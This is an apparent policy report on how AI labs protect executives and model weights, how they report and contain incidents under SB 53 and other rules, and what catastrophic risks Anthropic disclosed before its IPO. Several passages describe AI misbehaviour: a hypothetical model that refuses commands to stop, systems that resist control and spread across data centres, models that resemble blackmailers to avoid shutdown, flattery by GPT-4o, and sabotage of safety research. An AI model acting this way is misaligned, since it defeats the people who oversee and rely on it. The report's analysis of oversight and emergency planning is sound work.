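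People with much less protection than a chief executive also faced these dangers. Prosecutors charged the Texas man with attempting to kill a security guard as well as Altman (Barr, 2026, *Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail*). A guard outside an executive's house makes the executive safer by accepting some of the danger. San Francisco's district attorney called the attack "an extreme danger" to those around Altman and those who work for the company (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*). The same month, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor and left a note opposing data centres. The councillor had supported a data centre but was not on any AI company's staff.

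Technology founders are less opposed to having bodyguards than they used to be, according to Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *The backlash against Big Tech is getting violent*. Companies also consider giving their executives the same protection that competitors provide.

US public companies report such spending on their most senior executives in shareholder filings. The table shows the amounts for 2024. Meta's figure comes from its *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) and the others from Fortune (2025).

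| Company | Executive | Security spending, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | $24.4 million |
| Alphabet, Google's parent | Sundar Pichai | $6.8 million |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | $3.5 million |
| Apple | Tim Cook | $1.4 million |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | $1.1 million |
| Tesla | Elon Musk | $0.5 million |

Fortune gave a higher total for Zuckerberg, more than $27 million. This matches Meta's figure only if Fortune's total includes about $2.6 million for personal flights and some work on company property. The Tesla figure excludes any spending by Musk's other companies, such as xAI.

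Meta spent about $22.5 million on security for Zuckerberg and his family in 2025, 8 per cent less than in 2024. About $8.5 million of this was for Zuckerberg's security at home and on personal travel, and the other $14 million was an allowance for his and his family's security. Meta's four other named executives together received about $1.2 million in security services, before related tax payments, and nearly all of it went to the chief operating officer. These figures don't include spending on office guards, who also protect ordinary staff.

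Meta says it requires these security measures for Zuckerberg "for the company's benefit" because of his importance to Meta, and does not consider them a perk. It also cites specific threats, and says that people transfer their anger at the company to its founder. By this account, the measures protect the company and its shareholders as well as Zuckerberg. The same argument would apply to any company, in any industry, with a founder as famous and as hard to replace.

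Security spending has also risen outside the AI industry. The investment company Blackstone reported spending nearly $13.5 million in 2025, up 22.1 per cent in a year, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Early Look* (2026). HP's spending rose from $2,662 to $95,351. One reason was the murder of Brian Thompson, the chief executive of the health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024. Filings for 2025 don't cover companies' reactions to the attacks of April 2026.

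Private companies do not have to publish what they spend on executive security. Anthropic filed its first documents for a public sale of shares on 1 June 2026, but the filing was confidential (Garfinkle 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*), so it gave the public no figure for this spending at the time.

### Would a shelter serve the public or only the people inside?

Protecting the people who built a model could help everyone else. If a model escaped its developer's control, officials would urgently need the engineers who trained it and know where its copies might be running. Suppose only 30 people at a lab understand the model well enough to help shut it down. If an attacker killed half of them, the public would be in more danger, even if the attacker harmed nobody outside the lab. Health authorities vaccinate nurses first in an epidemic for a similar reason.

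A shelter for this purpose would need secure links to the lab's computers and to the government, and the people inside would need authority to act. The lab would choose people for the work they could do, so an engineer who could shut down a data centre might get a place ahead of a famous founder. Sutskever's remark, as Hao reported it, includes none of this. The researcher interrupted him just after he said "once we all get into the bunker", so it is not known what he expected the group to do there.

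The remark can also suggest that insiders expected a disaster and planned to escape it while everyone else suffered it. The strongest support for this view is that the bunker would come before the release of AGI. A lab decides when to release its own AGI, so one that believed its researchers needed a bunker could also choose to wait. The public would have no say in that decision and could not use the shelter. By contrast, when Americans feared nuclear war in the 1950s and 1960s, a federal agency urged ordinary citizens to prepare their own shelters. Leaders who trusted a bunker to protect them might also be more willing to take risks.

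Which view is fairer depends largely on whether the danger is specific to the people in the shelter. A foreign intelligence service might want to kidnap a leading AI researcher, but it has no reason to kidnap the bus driver across the street, and protecting the researcher takes nothing away from the driver. Most executive security guards against this kind of targeted threat. The alleged attacker in April, for example, chose Altman's house because Altman lived there. If the expected danger is a missile strike on the city, the driver needs shelter as much as the researcher does, and a lab that has reason to expect such a strike should warn the city. Sutskever's worry about governments could cover either kind of danger.

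Private preparations are weak evidence of what a person expects. Someone worth $1 billion could spend $2 million, or 0.2 per cent of that fortune, on a reinforced basement because of a disaster they think has a one in a thousand chance of happening. If a lab spent company money on a shelter and scheduled it to be finished before a particular model was released, that would be much stronger evidence, because its leaders would have linked their own product to a danger they took seriously enough to pay for. No public record shows that OpenAI did this.

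## In an emergency, who is told, and who protects the public?

When an AI model starts to cause serious harm, its developer may be the first to know, and a timely warning from the developer can help a whole city. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to alert their own staff first and then any authority that the law requires them to notify. California's SB 53 does not require a lab to warn the people in danger, although US rules for nuclear and chemical plants have provided for such warnings for decades.

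### From the first alarm to the outside report

OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its compliance framework. Anthropic describes its response to incidents in its compliance framework, and the Future of Life Institute summarised the steps in its 2026 index. Both companies leave nearly every step to their own staff.

| Step | Who acts | Whom the step mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
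| Detection | Monitoring software, employees, users, regulators or journalists | Anyone the model could harm |
| Triage | Lab staff | The lab, which must decide where to send its people |
| Containment | The lab's response team | The public, customers and the lab |
| Investigation | The lab's response team | The lab and its future customers |
| Outside reporting | Lab staff | The government, and the lab, which has to obey the law |

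To see what each step could do for the people at risk, suppose 300 hospitals use a model to order medicines. One night the model starts cancelling their insulin orders and continues despite commands to stop.

The first warning could come from outside the lab. OpenAI accepts support tickets and reporting forms as well as warnings from its own monitoring, so a pharmacist who notices the missing insulin could start the process. Anthropic has an email address for users' safety reports, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). Anyone can also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. The California Legislature requires the agency to review developers' reports but lets it choose whether to review reports from the public, such as the pharmacist's.

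Lab staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident and how serious it is. OpenAI's definitions are designed for quick operational decisions and cover more kinds of event than the law does. This helps the hospitals, because the lab can treat the cancelled orders as an emergency before any patient is harmed. Anthropic's staff decide whether an event is a "Serious AI Incident", a "Critical Safety Incident" or both. They notify an AI Incident Commander and assemble a team that includes subject experts. Neither OpenAI's outline nor the institute's summary of Anthropic's steps mentions an outsider who could challenge a rating that is too low, and such a mistake would delay every later step.

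Containment does the most for the public. If the lab replaces the faulty model with an earlier version, the cancellations stop at all 300 hospitals at once. But the hospitals still lack the insulin they ordered, and one with two days' supply urgently needs to know that its order was cancelled. Replacing the model also works only on computers that the lab controls, so the lab cannot recall a model whose weights someone has stolen or downloaded.

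The response team also investigates what caused the failure, how far it spread and what damage it did. Knowing the cause mainly helps the lab prevent a repeat, but a list of the affected hospitals could help patients straight away if the lab shares it.

Outside reporting is the last step in OpenAI's outline. The company checks whether a law requires a report and whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". That phrase could cover a public warning, but the company decides whether to issue one. Staff write the report from what they learned during the investigation and repairs. This order suits a report due in two weeks, but staff would have to write one due within a day while they were still trying to contain the incident.

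In the example, SB 53 might not require any report at first, because the loss of control has not yet hurt anyone. The lab would probably tell the hospitals, because they are its customers. Patients would depend on the hospitals to tell them.

Other labs have published less about emergencies. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* reports that Meta does risk assessments and threat modelling before release, and that Google DeepMind monitors its models throughout their use. These measures are mostly meant to prevent or detect an incident. The Canadian company Cohere has an incident response plan but gives no operational details. G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, has asked a governance board to develop such a plan.

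Labs also share some warnings with one another. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute noted that it did not name the companies or the types of incident. A rival may therefore hear of a problem before the public does. This is reasonable when the rival's model has the same weakness, because the rival can fix it.

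The public receives some information afterwards. Anthropic and OpenAI regularly publish reports on people who misused their models, and Meta has promised to update its public preparedness report if a model is involved in a major incident. Such reports help other people defend themselves against similar attacks, but they usually come too late to help the first victims.

### Five emergency capabilities

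For its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked companies which of these emergency capabilities they had:

1. They can return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and have tested this in the past year.
2. They can quickly tighten safeguards or switch off functions such as web browsing worldwide, and have tested this in the past year.
3. They have held at least one full live emergency drill in the past year.
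4. They have a formal plan with a threshold for starting an emergency response, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty roster.
5. They have a 24-hour communication protocol and contacts at government agencies for particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats.

Z.ai ticked all five. OpenAI answered in prose, and Anthropic referred the institute to its Responsible Scaling Policy, compliance framework and transparency website. Google DeepMind and Meta returned the survey, but the institute printed no answer to this question from either. Companies could skip questions, so a missing answer does not show that a company lacks these capabilities. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral did not return the survey.

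OpenAI wrote that it could quickly roll back models and restrict their functions. It had used a rollback in 2025, after an update made GPT-4o too flattering. It also reported formal plans with escalation thresholds, response leads and staff on call. It did not mention a live drill or 24-hour contacts with government agencies, which leaves some doubt about how fast it could reach the right official at night or on a weekend, even if its engineers were already at work.

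Z.ai's answer is harder to assess because the company has published no safety framework that outsiders could check it against. It gave the same answer for the previous edition of the index, which the Future of Life Institute published in late 2025. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o is better evidence that the company can roll back a model than a survey answer would be, because users could see the change. But an excessively flattering chatbot is a much easier problem than a model that resists its developer.

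None of the five capabilities involves warning the public. In another question in the 2026 survey, the institute asked whether companies had a written policy of notifying outside authorities when tests showed that a model was too dangerous to release, even if they never released it. One possible answer was a policy that also provided for a public statement once it was safe to make one. No company whose answer was printed chose that option.

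OpenAI answered that it had no such policy. This does not contradict its plan to report incidents, since the question was about test results. California also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but that could be too long to wait if a test reveals an urgent danger. Google DeepMind quoted its own framework, which commits it only to "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model poses a material risk to public safety that the company has not mitigated.

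Labs have only recently published outlines of how they would respond to incidents. In late 2025, the institute found no information on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI would report serious incidents. By June 2026, with SB 53 in force, Anthropic and OpenAI had published the descriptions of incident response it requires. The law may have prompted labs to publish their plans more than to write them, because OpenAI had already told the institute in 2025 that it had formal plans.

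### How soon must a lab report, and to whom?

California's rules, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all give labs deadlines for reporting. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the three, and the Future of Life Institute lists the deadlines in more detail.

| Rules | Usual deadline | Deadline for the most urgent cases |
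|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
| RAISE Act, New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred | 24 hours, on the same condition as in California |
| EU Code of Practice | Up to 15 days, depending on severity; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure |

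Suppose a lab discovers on the morning of Monday 1 March 2027 that its model, acting without human supervision, has attacked a power grid. The damage is permanent, and 60 hospital patients have died. If all three sets of rules apply, the lab must report to the EU by Wednesday and to New York by Thursday, but it has until 16 March to report to California. If more patients are in imminent danger, New York and California both require the lab to contact an authority by Tuesday morning. In California, this can be the police or any public safety agency suited to the incident.

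California gives labs 15 days to report an incident, which is hard to justify by the amount of paperwork. The state's form requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the lab was using the model internally. The 15 days begin only when the lab discovers the incident, although it may need time to confirm what happened. The EU asks for much more, including a timeline, the harm, the people affected and the root cause. It also expects updates every four weeks until the incident is over and a final report within 60 days of its end.

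A more serious weakness of the 24-hour rule in SB 53 is that it applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft of model weights does not become one until someone is hurt. Suppose an intruder steals a model's weights, and the lab learns that the intruder plans to use the model against a hospital network tonight. Patients are in imminent danger, but on a plain reading, SB 53 does not require the lab to contact anyone.

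Most responsible companies would call the police about the hospital network even without a duty to. But a lab's lawyers may be unsure whether the danger is real, and a clear duty would make their decision easier.

The California agency may also never receive some reports, because SB 53 allows it to accept a federal reporting rule as a substitute if the rule is at least roughly as strict. A lab that chose this option could comply by reporting to the federal government, even if that rule did not require it to tell California.

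The public cannot use California's public records law to obtain the reports. The Legislature explained that disclosure could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". The Attorney General and the Office of Emergency Services may pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but they must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, the lab's cybersecurity and national security. The list of recipients does not include cities, other states or foreign governments.

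From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also give the Legislature and the Governor a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The summary must be anonymous and combine information from different incidents. An incident in February 2027 might not appear in a summary until January 2028. If it was the only one that year, the agency might have to leave out most of the useful details to avoid identifying the lab.

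There are good arguments for keeping full reports confidential. A report might describe an unfixed weakness that an attacker could exploit. Labs may also be franker with officials if they don't expect their words to be published. But neither argument rules out a short public warning, just as a city can tell residents to boil their water without explaining how someone broke into the treatment plant.

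SB 53 does not require labs to warn the public directly, or require the Office of Emergency Services to issue a warning when it receives a report, though it does not stop either from doing so. Labs also report incidents to authorities under the EU Code and the RAISE Act, according to Zhang and colleagues and the Future of Life Institute, and neither source mentions a duty to warn the public.

Other laws sometimes fill part of this gap. California has long required companies to notify residents when an intruder obtains certain kinds of unencrypted personal data. So after a break-in, a lab might have to tell a customer that someone stole her passport number, but not that someone stole a model that could shut down her town's water supply.

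### What nuclear and chemical plants owe their neighbours

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its emergency planning rules after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. A large nuclear plant has an emergency zone of about 10 miles around it, where a radioactive cloud could expose people directly. A second zone, of about 50 miles, covers contaminated food and water. Residents of the inner zone receive information every year on what to do in an emergency.

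The operator must be able to notify state and local authorities within 15 minutes of declaring an emergency. The authorities then decide whether people should leave or stay indoors. For the most urgent cases, they need a system that can alert people in the inner zone within about another 15 minutes. A family near the plant could hear a siren about half an hour after the operator declares an emergency. The shortest deadline in SB 53 is 24 hours, and a lab can meet it without the public hearing about the danger.

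Every two years, each nuclear plant also holds a large exercise with state and local authorities, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency evaluates how well the response works outside the plant. In its question about a live drill, the Future of Life Institute did not ask whether any outsider took part.

In 1990, Congress called for two federal safety rules for chemical plants. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration wrote one to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency wrote the other to protect people and the environment outside the plant. Under the second rule, a company must estimate how far its worst possible chemical release could travel and how many people live within that distance. It must also coordinate with local emergency services and, if its own staff would respond to a release, have procedures for informing the public.

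A tank holding 3,000 pounds of chlorine is large enough to come under both rules. The company has to train the worker who repairs the valve and also consider the family half a mile away. A rule for workers alone might have left the family out, because a company can evacuate its own staff while the gas drifts towards the houses. SB 53 has no separate part for neighbours and does not require a lab to work out who they are or how to reach them.

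The comparison fails in one important way, because the people an AI model could harm do not all live in one place. A siren at a lab's headquarters in San Francisco would not warn patients in Nairobi if someone used a stolen model to attack their hospital. California's emergency agency could not issue a warning in Kenya either, and SB 53 does not require it to contact the Kenyan government.

AI labs also know less about the danger than nuclear operators, who can measure radiation and have a fairly good idea of what it does to people. A lab that has lost a model's weights may not know whether the thief plans to attack a bank, design a virus or sell the weights, and useful advice depends on which it is. Water companies might switch to manual controls, and doctors might look out for unusual infections. An ordinary person who hears only that "a dangerous model has escaped" cannot do much, and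 after several false alarms might ignore a real one.

For this reason, a lab's first call should often go to people who can act, such as hospital managers or the engineers who run a power grid. Labs could prepare by identifying who would be affected by each dangerous capability they find in testing. If a model is good at breaking into a particular type of industrial controller, those affected would be the factories and utilities that use the controller. A lab would not know all of them, but manufacturers and government agencies could help it find many.

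Other parts of the nuclear system would need less change to work for AI labs. Operators sort emergencies into levels agreed on in advance and report them quickly, and public officials decide what to tell residents. A lab is in a similar position to an operator because it knows its model better than any official does but has no authority to order an evacuation or close a water supply.

### Proposals for public emergency planning

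In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers set out how they would escalate an incident and train for it regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting. California adopted mandatory reporting two months later, when it passed SB 53.

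A shared threshold would have to rest on something people can observe. Somani and colleagues point out that early detection depends mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, and that a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. It would be easier to base an emergency response on whether a model has kept running for ten minutes after an order to stop than on whether it "intends" to escape. In the insulin example, staff could check this without working out why the model had disobeyed.

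China has gone further than California in including AI in its general emergency planning. Its national emergency plan, released in February 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to Zhang and colleagues. Official guidelines for generative AI services describe four levels of severity and follow the same four phases China uses for other disasters, from prevention and early warning to response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues found that China's current AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems, not catastrophes.

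The paper lists possible measures for each phase. During the response, a company would restrict access to the dangerous model and report to regulators "and/or the public", which leaves open whether the public would hear anything. After the emergency, the company would investigate without blaming individuals, so that staff would speak honestly, and would simulate past incidents to practise for the next one.

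The paper mainly recommends that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and keep safety frameworks. It compares this to requiring fire-resistant buildings, which it describes as more important here than fire escapes. Prevention deserves priority because it can remove the need to escape, but building codes normally require both fire resistance and fire escapes because some fires start anyway.

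Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, concentrates on what to do after prevention has failed. He sorts incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure people would have to shut down to regain control:

- In a Class 0 incident, the developer can stop the system itself, if necessary by shutting down a single data centre.
- In a Class 1 incident, authorities have to restrict data centres, networks or robots more widely.
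- In a Class 2 incident, they have to shut down critical infrastructure such as power supplies across large areas.

He also distinguishes accidents from cases in which an AI system resists control. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading when prices fall too fast. In the insulin example, software could freeze the model's orders as soon as cancellations reached five times the normal rate, which would protect patients before anyone at the lab woke up. Such devices are fairly cheap and easy to reset, so a false alarm would do limited damage.

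A system that resists control might adapt to an automatic response. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes that people escalate step by step, with more senior officials approving each harsher measure, and keep each measure in place until they have confirmed that the threat is gone. Some steps would have to be international, because if a model were running in five countries and only four shut down the data centres running it, the model could spread again from the fifth. He suggests that governments agree in advance on procedures for simultaneous shutdowns in accidents that cross borders.

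A shutdown meant to stop a dangerous AI system could itself become a disaster for the public. Gruetzemacher warns that a Class 2 shutdown would probably affect billions of people by disrupting food, water and medical care. He argues that governments should strengthen food and medicine supplies and provide backup power before they need to order one. This would save lives during a shutdown and make officials more willing to order one in time. For example, if officials need to cut a region's electricity for five days but its hospitals have fuel for only two, the order could kill patients, and officials may hesitate while the system spreads. Ten days of hospital fuel would make the decision much easier.

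Gruetzemacher's framework is theoretical, and a shutdown on that scale might not work against a very capable system. The preparations would still be useful in an ordinary blackout or a severe storm, which makes them easier to defend than measures that help only if an AI system escapes. But governments, hospitals and utilities would do most of the work. If taxpayers paid for it all, they would in effect be insuring the public against the labs' products, so there is a reasonable case for asking the labs to contribute.

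Labs have made their own proposals. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI suggested in 2026 that governments coordinate "containment playbooks" for AI systems that copy themselves and are hard to recall. Anthropic has put more emphasis on transparency. When it published its compliance framework, it listed the core features it wanted in a federal law, including published safety frameworks and whistleblower protection but not warnings to the public. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers define catastrophic risk in line with SB 53. If Congress also copied California's reporting rules, the weakness in the 24-hour duty would extend to the whole country.

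California could fix that weakness with a short amendment. The 24-hour duty could apply to any event involving a frontier model that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, even if no one has been hurt yet. The Legislature could also require the agency that receives the report to decide promptly whether to warn the people at risk, and to record its reasons if it decides not to. Officials would have to handle more false alarms, but in the case of the stolen model and the hospital network, they would have a chance to call the hospitals before the attack.

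## What do security and continuity plans keep safe?

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe how they guard their model weights. Guarding the weights protects the companies' property and keeps dangerous models away from criminals and hostile governments. The companies' main safety documents contain no comparable plan for a hospital or bank that relies on a model the lab has to switch off.

### Weights, training data and customer data

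In its compliance framework, OpenAI lists model weights, training data and customer data among its critical assets. It aims to keep them confidential, intact and available to the people who need them. Each asset also matters to people outside the company.

| Asset | What the company could lose | What other people could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Its most valuable product | Their safety, if a thief uses the model for attacks |
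| Training data | An advantage over rivals | Their privacy, or a reliable model if someone tampers with the data |
| Customer data | Its customers' trust | Their privacy and business secrets |

The public has a strong interest in keeping the weights secure. If a customer asks a lab's model for help with a biological weapon, the lab can block the answer and close the account. A thief with a copy of the weights can run the model on other computers, where the lab cannot see the requests, and can retrain it to stop refusing them.

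OpenAI encrypts its unreleased weights, logs who uses them and may require several people to approve access. It also runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Encryption keeps intruders out, while isolation protects people from the model by making it harder for the model to reach outside systems.

A lab and the public can have different interests when the lab discovers a security flaw. Suppose a lab finds that a flaw in a common login program has exposed its model weights. Everyone benefits if the lab stays quiet for a few days, because attackers could use the details before a fix is ready. Once the lab has fixed its own systems, further silence mainly protects its reputation, while other companies that use the program remain exposed. Anthropic distinguishes between these interests when it redacts its Risk Reports, listing intellectual property and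 public safety as separate grounds.

They can also differ over whether the weights should exist at all. In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic promised to delete a model's weights if it could not secure them to the required standard and no interim measure was good enough. A company that saw the weights only as property would be unlikely to promise to destroy them, so the promise was good evidence that the policy put the public first, at least on paper. Anthropic expected to need such steps only rarely. The current version, 3.4, no longer includes the promise.

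### Employees as insiders

Security staff worry about colleagues as well as outsiders, because an employee may already have the access a hacker would have to steal. OpenAI screens its employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors its internal systems for unusual activity. In this part of OpenAI's plan, staff appear mainly as a possible threat.

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard applied to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It required protection against criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and "basic" insiders, but not against governments that specifically targeted the company. In 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also excluded "sophisticated" insiders.

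"Sophisticated" described any employee who had lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who could request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with no skill or training as a spy could qualify. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. For weapons, it was mainly concerned about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought theft was a less likely cause of this than a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any request. It also said that few employees could steal the weights, so they did not change the risk much. For models that automate AI research, it was more worried about sabotage by the model itself, which does not require theft.

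The argument about numbers is incomplete. If one engineer posted the weights on a public website, thousands of people could download them, which is the widespread access Anthropic feared. Anthropic could reasonably reply that an employee is very unlikely to do this. But the company narrowed the standard, and so relaxed a requirement, only eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4.

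Under its current policy, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also plans closer monitoring for AI that could replace all of its researchers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically speeds up AI progress. Under this plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", Anthropic would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems.

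Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which companies with such models should be able to show that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access could not use them to cause a catastrophe. The controls should bind everyone "up to and including the company's CEO". Anthropic does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. Controls on junior staff alone protect the company from its employees but leave the public exposed to misuse by the chief executive, who could misuse a powerful model on a larger scale than a junior engineer could.

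Strict access rules can also protect the staff. If three people must approve every copy of the weights, a foreign spy gains little by threatening one of them. This might protect a researcher better than a bunker would, and it costs much less.

### What customers can expect during an outage

Continuity promises to business customers usually appear in contracts. Cloud software suppliers often promise that a service will be available for a certain percentage of each month. A promise of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month. If the supplier misses the target, the usual remedy is a credit on the customer's bill. If an outage forced a clinic that pays $20,000 a month to cancel 50 appointments, the clinic might get a $2,000 credit, but its patients would get nothing from the supplier.

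Outside standards also give customers some assurance. OpenAI reports that it is certified under ISO 27001, an international information security standard whose controls include preparing systems for disruption. It also has SOC 2 audits, in which an independent auditor tests a company's controls. These audits always cover security, but the company chooses whether they also cover availability. OpenAI's compliance framework does not list the areas its audits cover, so readers cannot tell from it whether auditors have tested how well the company would recover from an outage.

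Banks need firmer promises because their customers depend on them for wages and payments. Under the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank that relies on a technology supplier for an important function must have a plan for leaving that supplier. The contract must require the supplier to maintain and test contingency plans, and to keep the service running for a transition period while the bank moves elsewhere. These rules protect depositors as well as banks, but lawmakers wrote them mainly for breakdowns, failing suppliers and ended contracts, whereas a lab that discovers its model is dangerous may need to stop it within minutes.

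### When safety requires a shutdown

Neither OpenAI's compliance framework nor Anthropic's current Responsible Scaling Policy explains what would happen to customers who depend on a model if the company withdrew it in an emergency. The companies may cover this in private contracts or internal plans.

Anthropic came closer to an answer in version 2.2. If interim measures could not make a deployed model safe enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one. Among equally safe interim measures, it would choose those that changed the customer's experience least. This order is sensible because it puts safety before convenience. Anthropic also promised to prepare and practise procedures for restricting access in an emergency. That promise is missing from the list of governance commitments in version 3.4, although California's SB 53 now requires the company to describe how it responds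 to critical safety incidents.

A weaker replacement would help many customers but not all. A company that uses a model to draft emails would hardly notice the change, but a hospital that uses one to read emergency scans would need to know whether the replacement can read them accurately, and it could not safely find out during a crisis.

Suppose 200 hospitals use the same model for their scans, and a sudden shutdown would cause two extra deaths a day for the five days it took to find enough radiologists, or ten in total. If leaving the model on for those five days carried a 5 per cent chance of an attack that killed 5,000 people, the expected number of deaths would be 250, and the lab should shut it down at once. If the chance were 0.05 per cent, the expected number would be 2.5, and a five-day handover would be better. In practice nobody would know the probability that precisely. If the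 hospitals had already arranged for radiologists to take over within an hour, the lab could shut the model down without guessing the probability.

The lab's own interests could distort this decision. A shutdown would certainly cost it revenue and might lead customers to sue, while the harm from waiting is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people. The temptation to wait grows as customers depend more on a model. Labs could reduce that temptation by requiring hospitals, banks and other critical customers to test a fallback before they start using a model, and by stating in their contracts that a safety shutdown is not a breach.

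Some customers would resist such a term. The US government objects to a supplier having this kind of power, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. In February 2026 President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance inside the United States (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its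 models was a security risk.

The government's worry is understandable, since an army can't rely on a tool that its supplier might disable during a battle. But if a model became dangerous, the public would depend on the supplier's ability to change or stop it. Anthropic has warned investors that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections. If these included a promise never to cut a customer off, an emergency shutdown would become harder.

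### What investors learn about catastrophic risks

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, usually a Form S-1, that describes the risks to investors. Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October 2026. On 18 November, the company priced the shares at $83 and sold about 956 million of them, which would raise roughly $79 billion before costs (Anthropic, 2026).

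The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. At 69,800 words, it is more than four times as long as the one Facebook, now Meta, published before its own IPO, according to figures in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

Anthropic tells investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It warns that its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could undermine that work. It says it may also become less able to measure how well aligned its models are. Mills adds that AI agents may work too fast for human reviewers to check, and that models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail, sometimes to avoid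 being shut down.

Commentators disagreed about how frank this was. Mills called the risk factors the wildest in the history of public offerings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company had played down the danger, mentioning existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. Both can be right, because Mills was comparing Anthropic with other companies, while Mowshowitz was judging it against his own view of the danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, which is far more alarming than a general warning that the risk exists.

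Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the company had written little about the risks to everyone else, and argued that AI needs a second kind of prospectus. An IPO filing is meant to inform people who might buy shares, so its focus is poor evidence that Anthropic cares more about investors than about the public. The case for a second prospectus is stronger, because investors who find the risks too high can decline to buy shares, but a family can't opt out of the risk that someone could use a stolen model to shut down its water supply.

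The filing also gives reason to doubt that victims would be fully compensated. Anthropic warns that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. By Mowshowitz's account, the company had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. With the proceeds it would have about $210 billion, less than half of what it would need to cover a disaster that caused $500 billion in damage. Victims might also have to compete with other creditors, because Anthropic has $750 billion in computing commitments.

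Some business partners may have better protection. Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without an upper limit. Companies usually make such promises to customers and suppliers. They could help the public indirectly, for example if patients sued a hospital and the lab had to cover the hospital's costs. But even without a limit, a partner can recover only what the company is able to pay.

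Other labs have told investors less about catastrophe or have not yet made their disclosures public. OpenAI filed its draft confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders could not read its warnings at that point (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). SpaceX, which owns xAI, disclosed a wide range of legal and regulatory risks connected with xAI's chatbot Grok (Swift, 2026, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks*). Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX warned it might lose access to some markets because of investigations into sexually abusive images made with xAI's technology. SpaceX lists this harm to the people in the images as a risk because the company could lose sales.

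The public may sometimes learn of a cyberattack sooner through investor rules than through safety laws. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires listed companies to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A theft of Anthropic's weights would very probably qualify. Under SB 53, a theft that has hurt nobody does not have to be reported. People at risk could read the notice to investors, but it might not explain how anyone else could protect themselves.

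### Does Anthropic protect its retired models?

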